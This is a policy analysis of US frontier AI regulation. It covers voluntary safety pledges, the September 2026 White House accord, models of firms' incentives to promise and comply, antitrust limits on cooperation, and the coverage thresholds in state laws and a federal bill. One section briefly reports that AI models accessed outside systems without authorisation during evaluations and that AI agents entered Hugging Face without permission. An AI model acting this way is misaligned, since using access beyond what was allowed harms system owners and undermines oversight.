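# Binding Rules Behind Voluntary AI Safety Commitments: US Frontier AI Law and the Companies It Does Not Reach

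## What the AI companies have promised and what US law already requires

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. That limit is hard to define in a statute, so most US texts instead count a model as frontier if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it. A single chip performing a quadrillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many. Developers finish in months by running tens of thousands of chips at once. A company that has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. Lawmakers who want to spare smaller firms add a revenue or spending threshold and put the heavier duties on "large" frontier developers. The best-known American frontier developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

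Since 2023 these companies have promised to run tests before release, publish safety plans and, most recently, give outside evaluators desks in their offices. Most of these are voluntary commitments, meaning safety promises that no law requires a company to make. A legal backstop is a binding rule or power that applies when a company does not make such a promise, or makes it and breaks it. The two cases need different laws, because a rule against deceiving customers can reach a company that published a promise and broke it, but is hard to apply to one that promised nothing. A holdout is a company that declined a commitment its competitors accepted.

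AI developers explain their safety promises by first pointing to the dangers of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), names loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He thinks commercial competition can make all of these worse. His remedy has long been a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as they do on price or quality. Recruitment is supposed to encourage this. Amodei describes asking new hires who joined because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, who quotes this passage from Amodei's later writing in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that the effect is real. But he objects that Anthropic must also race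 to build superintelligence in order to lead by example, which draws others into that race, and that the standard at "the top" is still far too low.

### Four kinds of promise

A pledge to government is a public promise that companies make to politicians, usually at an event. The Biden White House obtained the first important one in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test models before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the model's trained parameters) from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The pledge covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and the companies said they intended to follow it until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

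The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Signatories from outside the United States included Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, and Samsung and Naver from South Korea. Each company promised to publish a plan stating at what point a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that point.

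A safety framework, which some statutes call a "frontier AI framework", is a developer's published plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. Anthropic's is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which adds safeguards as models reach specified levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Under such a framework, a developer names a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, tests each new model for it, and commits in advance to security measures and restrictions if the tests find it. The weakness is that the same company writes the thresholds, runs much of the testing, judges the results and can revise the document when it likes.

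The Biden administration founded the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum giving the centre access to major new models before and after release, so that its staff could test them and send the companies their findings. This access depends on the developer's consent.

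It has become less clear how free that consent is. In June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the group worked without published criteria or defined timelines. De Mooy saw no legal basis for the process, only government pressure and the labs' likely calculation that resisting would hurt them more than complying. The labs had a real example to consider, because Anthropic's frontier models were shut down for nineteen days in the same weeks under an export control order. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the leading companies met officials at the White House in early August to clear up the confusion,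 but the administration kept the framework secret. De Mooy accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle, but objects that outsiders cannot tell whether the government is following a review process or exercising its discretion.

Agreements among competitors are the least developed of the four. The concept paper *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which developers stop certain work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities and resume only once it meets safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions. In the loosest, each company pauses voluntarily, under public pressure. In the second, developers agree collectively to pause under certain conditions. In the third, one auditor tests several companies' models, and all the companies pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. An agreement among rivals to hold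 back a product also raises antitrust questions, because the Sherman Act forbids competitors from combining to restrain trade.

### Amodei's essay and the embedded evaluators

Anthropic had supported state bills that required developers to publish safety information, but in June 2026 its head, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that promises and disclosure were not enough. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wanted mandatory testing by qualified third parties for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for automated AI research that could accelerate those risks. He also wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw a model. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before they fly.

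In his September essay, Amodei discussed what companies could do without waiting for Congress. He wrote that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up, and he proposed three steps. First, Anthropic alone would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and, during training, examine models' alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended). Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with governments involved where necessary. Third, there would be coordination with authoritarian governments, which he admitted would be much harder. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that his company would also adopt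 the evaluator idea. Musk endorsed the essay but, as Outlook India reported, thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

Anthropic gave details on 15 October. Six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Their access excluded customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can challenge these in public without revealing the redacted material.

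METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators on the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to the same sort of redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started on the lowest tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter in one of Anthropic's risk reports.

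This is far more specific than anything the companies promised in 2023, and its most valuable part is the right to publish over the company's objection. However, no statute would stop Anthropic from taking the laptops back. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The companies also choose their own reviewers, which is one reason experts question the reviewers' independence. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will produce any meaningful oversight. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, found that too few people have the right skills to staff the outside auditors that the strongest legislative proposals rely on.

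### The White House Accord of 29 September 2026

About two weeks after the essay, Trump gathered technology executives at the White House. The meeting produced a one-page document, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it.) Six executives signed the accord alongside Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

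Others attended the meeting but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and AMD's Lisa Su among them. Amazon and Microsoft had both joined the 2023 pledge. They may not have been offered the new accord, so their absence does not show that they refused it, but it does leave two very large AI businesses outside.

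The signatories set out four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording:

1. Internal controls. Each company is to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models in training and in deployment, around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It is also to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
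2. An internal checking team, with the authority to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. "An independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether those same controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

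The phrase about hacking follows several reported incidents. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) points out that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without authorisation during evaluations, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own. The best known of these happened in July, when a large number of AI agents entered Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without permission.

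The accord reads most naturally as a general opinion about what every frontier developer ought to do, followed by a declaration that the six signatories will do it. Mascellino and the National Law Review both describe the layers as things companies "should" do. The final sentence of the accord is firmer, with the signatories declaring that, whether or not the law requires these steps, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the document as "mandating" the layers, which is too strong for a text with no legal force.

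The accord attaches no consequence to that declaration. It sets no penalty or deadline and puts no federal agency in charge of checking compliance. The signatories named no auditor and, as the National Law Review observes, set no qualifications, independence test or method for one, and no duty to publish the results. The accord also doesn't specify what a board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem. The third layer is narrower than it looks, because an auditor who asks whether controls work "as intended" is measuring them against the company's own intentions, so a company with modest controls could pass if they worked perfectly. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they may eventually adopt a common standard, but the accord sets no date for one.

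Trump called the accord "morally binding" and likened it to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that his AI adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it "a start". The accord's text is consistent with either view: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." That is weaker than the 2023 pledge, whose signatories wrote as though regulation would eventually replace their promises. Amodei has since gone further than the accord. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation and the voluntary steps Anthropic had already taken towards them.

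### The law in December 2026

So far, only states have passed binding laws on frontier AI developers. The main statutes are those of California, New York and Illinois, which Wiblin calls the flagship AI laws in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. State laws require developers to report safety incidents, for example, but LaRoche (2026) notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that they leave open what investigation must follow. Congress has passed no frontier AI statute, and Trump still opposes one, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Federal officials are meanwhile looking at older powers. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission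 investigation of several AI companies and a White House task force that is considering how existing liability law applies to them. Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One House Democrat is already reworking a frontier AI bill. But overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so any federal statute will need either Trump's consent or the support of a substantial number of Republicans.

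## When a voluntary promise needs law behind it

The chance that Congress will pass a frontier AI law affects companies before the law exists. A company that expects a rule may volunteer for something similar in the hope of preventing it. Economists worked out this logic in the 1990s for polluting factories, which often signed voluntary agreements with environmental regulators. The same logic applies to AI with some changes. It is useful to consider the decision to make a promise separately from the later decision to keep it.

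### Deciding whether to promise

The basic condition goes back to Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of lecture slides based on Charles Kolstad's economics textbook, gives a simple version. A firm accepts a voluntary agreement when

Cv ≤ r × Cm

Cv is the cost of meeting the voluntary agreement. Cm is the cost of obeying the rule legislators would otherwise pass, and r is the probability that they would pass it. Cv is usually lower than Cm, even when the result is the same, because a company acting voluntarily can choose its own methods.

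In an invented example, a developer called Alder is asked to commit voluntarily to outside safety testing, which would cost it $40 million a year. A statute requiring the same tests would raise the cost to $100 million because of fixed procedures and paperwork. If signing the commitment would prevent the statute, Alder signs only when it thinks refusing would leave more than a 40% chance of a statute. At 30%, refusing has an expected cost of $30 million, which is less than the cost of signing, but at 50% the expected cost rises to $50 million.

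At 30%, Alder might still offer a smaller programme. It would pay up to $30 million to remove the threat of legislation, and a regulator who doubts that legislators will act may well accept the offer. So companies tend to make fewer and weaker promises when legislation is less likely. In the model in Segerson and Miceli's earlier working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), firms also generally agree to cut pollution further when legislation is more likely.

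All this assumes that signing prevents the statute, which it may not. Suppose the chance of a statute is 50% if Alder refuses and 30% if it signs. Refusing still costs an expected $50 million. Signing costs $40 million if no statute follows and $100 million if one does, an expected $58 million, so Alder now refuses. The signatories of the White House accord, which leaves open the possibility of legislation, were in something like this position. If they signed for self-interested reasons, heading off legislation can't have been their only reason.

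The value of r is also changing. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's client alert, predicts a dramatic increase in state and federal legislative activity after the Democratic victories in November. The president's veto power still makes a federal statute less likely.

Firms have other reasons to volunteer, and Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, builds them into a fuller condition:

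Bv + S − Cv − qL ≥ r(Bm − Cm − qL) + (1 − r)(B0 − pL)

The left side is the firm's expected payoff if it volunteers. Bv is its income from sales, plus any goodwill it earns by volunteering, and S is any subsidy. L is what an accident would cost the firm in damages and lost business, and q is the chance of an accident with the safety measures in place. The right side is the firm's expected payoff if it waits. With probability r, the law requires it to adopt the same measures, which earns less goodwill and usually costs more. Otherwise it carries on without them, with income B0 and a higher chance of an accident, p. If we ignore sales, subsidies and accidents, this reduces to the simple condition.

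With no threat of regulation and no subsidy, the condition becomes

(Bv − B0) + (p − q)L ≥ Cv

The firm volunteers only if extra sales and avoided accident losses cover the cost. Both are doubtful for the worst AI risks. Segerson points out that safety doesn't affect demand for "credence goods", whose safety buyers can't judge even after repeated use. A customer soon notices if a chatbot gives wrong answers or leaks data, but can't tell whether its developer properly tested whether it would help with biological weapons. Segerson also notes that even a firm that is strictly liable for all damage may not pay for all of it, because victims may not sue, may lose in court, or may find that the firm has too few assets. A catastrophe could easily cost more than any AI company is worth. So customers and courts can do a good deal to make AI reliable in everyday use, but for catastrophic risk much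 more depends on r.

### Deciding whether to keep the promise

Segerson's condition assumes that a firm that volunteers will comply. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, drops that assumption because almost no such agreement is legally binding. In his model, a regulator who catches a firm not complying can only go back to Congress and ask for the law. The firm therefore compares the cost of complying now with the cost of legislation later, including what it would spend on lobbying to weaken the law. Because the cost of legislation comes later, it counts for less, and a firm that heavily discounts the future may sign with no intention of complying, only to delay the law.

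This ought to worry anyone relying on promises from AI developers. A company that expects the next two years to settle who leads the industry won't worry much about a law that arrives in the third. Lobbying weakens the threat further, because a firm has less to fear from a law it can help to water down. But a watered-down law also achieves less, and in some of Glachant's cases a voluntary agreement does more good than legislation, even though firms keep it imperfectly.

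A legal backstop can replace this distant threat with a penalty for the breach itself. A company then keeps its promise when

G < d × F + R

G is what the company gains from the breach, d is the chance that someone detects it, F is the penalty, and R is the expected loss of reputation. R also depends on detection, since an undetected breach does not harm the company's reputation.

Suppose Alder has signed, and its outside testers find a problem that would take two months to fix. Releasing the model anyway would bring in an extra $60 million. If the public found out, Alder would lose $75 million in future business. These figures are also invented.

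| Chance of detection | Penalty if caught | Expected penalty | Expected reputation loss | Total expected loss | Does Alder keep its promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | $0 | $15m | $15m | No |
| 20% | $100m | $20m | $15m | $35m | No |
| 50% | None | $0 | $37.5m | $37.5m | No |
| 50% | $100m | $50m | $37.5m | $87.5m | Yes |

With these numbers, neither a penalty nor better detection is enough on its own. If detection stayed at 20%, the penalty would have to exceed $225 million to change Alder's decision. Evaluators with desks inside the company, like those Anthropic now has, raise d but leave F at zero.

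If Alder instead sold mainly to banks and hospitals, and stood to lose over $120 million of business if caught, a 50% chance of detection would keep it honest without a penalty. The formula also leaves out conscience. Some managers will hold back a model they think is dangerous even when releasing it would be more profitable, and several frontier developers have recruited people who care a great deal about safety. The law matters most when those people are absent or their colleagues overrule them.

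### A competitor that never promised

The result changes if Alder has a rival, Birch, that declined to sign. Birch releases its model without fixing a similar problem and starts to take Alder's customers. Waiting two months would now cost Alder another $40 million, so its gain from breaking the promise rises from $60 million to $100 million. That is more than the $87.5 million it expects to lose in the last row of the table, so the penalty is no longer enough to keep Alder to its promise.

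A penalty that applies only to broken promises doesn't cover Birch, which made none. A statute that covers both companies changes Birch's incentives as well. If Birch expects Alder to wait, it would gain $60 million by rushing but expect to lose $87.5 million, so it waits too. But if each company expects the other to rush, each stands to gain $100 million by rushing, so both rush. A penalty above $125 million would prevent this, because each company would then do better to wait whatever its rival did.

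A Lawfare article on an industry-wide pause similarly says that the labs failed to stop because none could be confident that the others would follow. Anthropic ran into this difficulty with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Lawfare, Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others have stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

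There is a serious argument for Anthropic's change. If one careful company stops while its rivals carry on, the less careful ones pull ahead, and the world may be no safer. But the new position makes the commitment weakest when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to neglect safety. Anthropic also changed its policy openly, so a law that punished companies only for breaking promises, and not for withdrawing them, would not have applied.

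A voluntary scheme can succeed despite holdouts. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical factories, each emitting 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants to cut the total from 20 units to 16, and will tax both factories at $4 a unit if they miss that target. If both cut to 8 units, each makes a profit of $96. If one refuses, the other can still meet the target by cutting to 6, which leaves it with $84 and the holdout with $100. If neither cuts, both pay the tax and make $64 each. So once one factory has refused, the other still earns more by making the whole cut itself, and the regulator's target is met.

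This works because the regulator cares only about total pollution, and one factory's extra cuts make up for what the other won't do. Safety tests on AI models don't add up that way, because Birch's model is just as dangerous however thoroughly Alder tests its own. A voluntary scheme can lower total risk if some developers join, but the volunteers can't make up for a holdout whose model could cause a catastrophe. Even with pollution, Dawson and Segerson found that leaving the cuts to one factory has a cost. The two factories together make $184 before tax when one does all the cutting, compared with $192 when the tax makes them share it.

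### What companies did after promising

Companies don't publish sums like Alder's, so the evidence has to come from their behaviour. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on the 2023 pledge: the seven original signatories, eight that joined that September, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They broke the pledge's eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it met each indicator, and gave it a zero where they found none.

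The average score was 53%, with a range from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, had the six highest scores. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia.

These scores don't show that companies broke 47% of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required them to report anything to the public, and a company has good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. Some signatories hardly develop models of their own, and Apple had had only five months to act on its commitments. We also can't infer from the scores what the companies would have done without the pledge. The scores are much better evidence that broken promises are hard to detect, since a careful team with hundreds of documents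 often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its word, and the White House had set up no way to find out. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, saying what they did about each part of it.

The chemical industry has a longer record. Its main American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's favourable rating in opinion polls fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Careless firms were damaging the reputation of careful ones, so the careful firms had a reason to bring the others up to standard. AI developers are in a similar position.

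King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes how the programme worked. All of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt it. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company had to have a programme for reducing waste, for example, but could decide how much waste to cut. Each company assessed its own progress every year and submitted a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the rules, but it had never done so.

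King and Lenox compared members with non-members and concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. They had considered two predictions. The first was that shame, shared values and the exchange of good methods would improve members' behaviour even without penalties. The second was that poor performers would join to hide among the good ones, or would adopt the codes on paper and do little else. Their conclusion was closer to the second. They also explain that such a scheme can do harm by making companies look alike, so that outsiders find it harder to identify the bad ones, and by letting a careless member argue after an accident that it followed accepted practice. Signing an AI safety pledge could help a careless AI company in the same ways.

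The industry replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had since replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Lenox told the paper that the chemical industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. King later said in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful schemes rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, often use third parties to check compliance, and have some way of revising their rules.

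American nuclear plant operators run their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which assesses their plants. King and Lenox report that the institute has twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can carry out its own inspection. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The institute didn't need the power to close a plant, because it could turn to a regulator that had it. No federal agency has a comparable standing role over frontier AI developers, although the government has used export controls to force one shutdown.

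Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, looked at which organisations follow through on a commitment to regulate themselves. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to do so. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on an organisation's existing wish to behave well but can't replace deterrent enforcement. This fits the evidence from the chemical industry. A voluntary scheme gets most from companies that would have behaved fairly well anyway and least from those that cause the most worry. A regulator deciding where to send inspectors would do better to look at a company's compliance record than at the pledges it has signed.

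### Why competitors can't do the policing

In principle, careful AI companies could punish careless ones by expelling them from industry bodies, refusing to share safety research with them, or agreeing not to do business with them. But antitrust law exists partly to stop rivals from acting together against a competitor, and a court can't easily tell whether the rivals are punishing a company for being reckless or for being quick and cheap. King and Lenox give antitrust rules as one reason the chemical association had so little control over its members.

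An agreed pause is riskier still because it restricts supply as a cartel does, even if the motives are much better. According to Lawfare's article, antitrust law might condemn a pause before anyone has designed it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may also deter labs from milder cooperation, such as testing models together, sharing information and pooling resources, even when the benefits are clear.

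It is unclear how much cooperation antitrust law forbids, and some of the damage comes from that uncertainty. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks policymakers already have the tools to fix the problem. For instance, the Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a particular arrangement. That might make joint testing legally safe, but it wouldn't let the companies discipline a rival that stays out.

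A statute avoids most of the difficulty. If the law orders each developer to run certain tests and wait for the results, the developers don't have to make an agreement with one another. Antitrust law also leaves rivals largely free to lobby together for such a statute. So if companies can't impose a standard on a holdout without legal risk, they can ask the government to do it. This is one innocent explanation for their calls for regulation, though critics have offered a less flattering one.

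### Objections to adding law

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has called the labs' safety campaign a "moat" strategy, meaning one that keeps competitors out, according to the newsletter AI Central. On this view, the leading companies want regulation because they can afford it and smaller rivals can't. AI Central applies the argument to the White House accord. Its signatories already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so if Congress turned the accord into law, they would already comply with rules they had written themselves. Smaller developers, independent researchers and those who publish their models' weights would have to build all of this from scratch.

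The economics behind this is sound. A testing programme that costs $40 million a year takes 0.2% of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, and 10% at one with $400 million. Self-interested support for regulation is also common enough to appear in textbooks. According to SRCC's slides, firms sometimes take voluntary action to promote regulations that disadvantage their competitors.

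A rule can serve an incumbent's interests and still be a good rule. Large airlines can bear the cost of aircraft inspections more easily than small ones, but few passengers would want to do without the inspections. Exempting smaller companies solves most of the cost problem, but it doesn't help a company that has just grown past the limit, and it doesn't stop the biggest companies from shaping the rules to suit themselves. AI Central itself points out that the accord falls short of what its signatories had been demanding in public. That could mean they never wanted much, or that the White House wouldn't give them more. Either way, legislators have good reason to take advice on a rule's content from people who don't work for the signatories.

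Another objection is that nobody yet knows how to test a frontier model properly, so a law passed now would lock in bad methods. Wang and colleagues accept that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches. Similarly, Segerson points out that a rule prescribing how a firm must work can cost more than one that sets a result and lets the firm find the cheapest way to achieve it.

Setting a required result is difficult for frontier AI. Lawmakers can measure bacteria in meat, but not the probability that a model will help someone cause a catastrophe. One answer is to require each company to write and follow its own safety plan, which can change as testing improves. But Responsible Care suggests what can go wrong when companies choose their own targets. An agency that updates the required tests every year or two could do better, if it had staff who understood them. The objection is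 a strong reason to keep detailed test procedures out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to delay duties that don't depend on the state of the science, such as giving evaluators access, reporting serious incidents and telling the truth about which tests a company has run.

The last objection is that companies will promise less if their promises are legally enforceable. There are already signs of this. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The advice is sound, but some clients will respond by publishing vaguer plans or none. If only companies that make promises can be penalized, Birch is better off than Alder from the start.

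Some of those lost promises would have been worth little, because a company that withdraws a commitment as soon as someone can enforce it probably had doubts about keeping it. Others would be a real loss, because a company might sincerely aim for a standard it isn't sure of reaching, and the public is better off if it says so and tries. Lawmakers can protect promises of that sort by penalising a company more heavily for hiding a failure than for admitting it promptly. They can also set a minimum duty for every frontier developer, so that a company can't avoid the basic obligations by promising nothing. Companies could still earn credit by promising more.

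## Choosing which companies a rule covers

A minimum duty for every frontier developer applies only to companies that meet the definition of a frontier developer, which most US texts base on the amount of computing used in training.

Lawmakers use the amount of computing used to train a model as a proxy for whether it could help cause a catastrophe, because models trained with more computing have generally been more capable. A law that applied directly to dangerous models would match lawmakers' concern more closely, but nobody would know whether it applied to a model until someone had tested it, and a company that preferred not to know could avoid testing. A developer plans and pays for its computing in advance, so it knows early whether it will exceed a computing threshold. This is harder for outsiders to check because companies often keep the figure secret.

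### The tests in three state laws and a federal bill

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became the model for other states' tests of which companies to cover. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* originally defined a large developer by its total spending on computing, with a threshold of $100 million in the version passed in 2025, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California's definition instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, became law in July 2026 with the same thresholds as California's. A Utah bill with nearly identical tests died in the state Senate, according to Broadband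 Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The main proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Trahan has since announced changes to how it would treat state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported in late November that the full text of the new version had not been released, so the thresholds below come from the July bill.

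| Test | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Over $500 million in the previous calendar year | Over $500 million in the previous calendar year | Over $500 million in the previous calendar year | Over $50 million in the previous 36 months |
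| AI spending of a "large" developer | No test | No test | No test | At least $1 billion in the previous 36 months |
| "Very large" developer | No such tier | No such tier | No such tier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the previous 36 months |
| Affiliates' money | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Who can change the numbers | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature | Commerce Department can raise them; only Congress can lower them |

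Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, all frontier developers must publish basic facts about new models, report serious incidents and avoid misleading people about catastrophic risk. Large ones must also publish a safety framework and follow it. But the state attorneys general can seek the laws' main civil penalties only against large developers. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines against frontier developers of any size and would require very large ones to hire an independent verification organization.

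The state and federal money tests also differ in timing. A company that sells nothing in 2026 and $2 billion of services in 2027 doesn't become large under the state laws until January 2028. Under the federal bill, a developer would add up its last 36 months on the first day of every month, so the same company could become large within weeks, provided it had already spent $1 billion on AI. The bill's threshold of $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year, so some developers that are small under the state laws would be large under the bill.

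The bill defines AI spending as money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company treats it in its accounts. It doesn't list the cost of running models for customers. A company that uses one data centre both to train models and to serve customers would have to split the cost between the two uses, and a company with AI spending close to $1 billion would have a reason to assign more of it to serving customers.

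Counting affiliates (parent companies, subsidiaries and sister companies) stops a rich group from escaping a rule by putting its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. SB 53 covers affiliates that control one another "directly or indirectly", but the FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a parent company that owns its AI subsidiary directly, which the sponsors can't have intended. A court might overlook the mistake, but the sponsors could fix it in a few words while they are rewriting the bill.

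None of the definitions of a large developer combines the computing used by affiliated companies. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and its sister company improves it with another 5 × 10^25. The finished model has taken 1.3 × 10^26 operations, but neither company used more than 10^26 itself. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group of people or companies acting in concert, which should cover the two companies together. SB 53 contains no such wording, so California would find it harder to argue that they are covered.

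### Four invented companies

Cedar is a research lab that trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Over the past three years it has spent $4 billion on AI and earned $30 million.

Elm sells business software and earns $2 billion a year. It downloaded a model that another company had trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and fine-tuned it with 10^24 more. It has spent $200 million on AI over three years.

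Hawthorn earns $3 billion a year and has spent $6 billion on AI in three years. By training efficiently, it has matched last year's best models with only 9 × 10^25 operations.

Rowan trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and lets only its own staff use it. Rowan's other products earned $900 million last year and $2 billion over three years, and the company has spent $3 billion on AI.

Assuming that all four do business and run their models in the three states, they come out as follows.

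| Company | California and New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Frontier developer, but not large | Frontier developer, but not large | Frontier developer, but not large |
| Elm | Probably outside the law | Unclear, but large if the law applies | Unclear, but not large if the bill applies |
| Hawthorn | Outside the law | Outside the law | Outside the bill |
| Rowan | Large | Large | Large |

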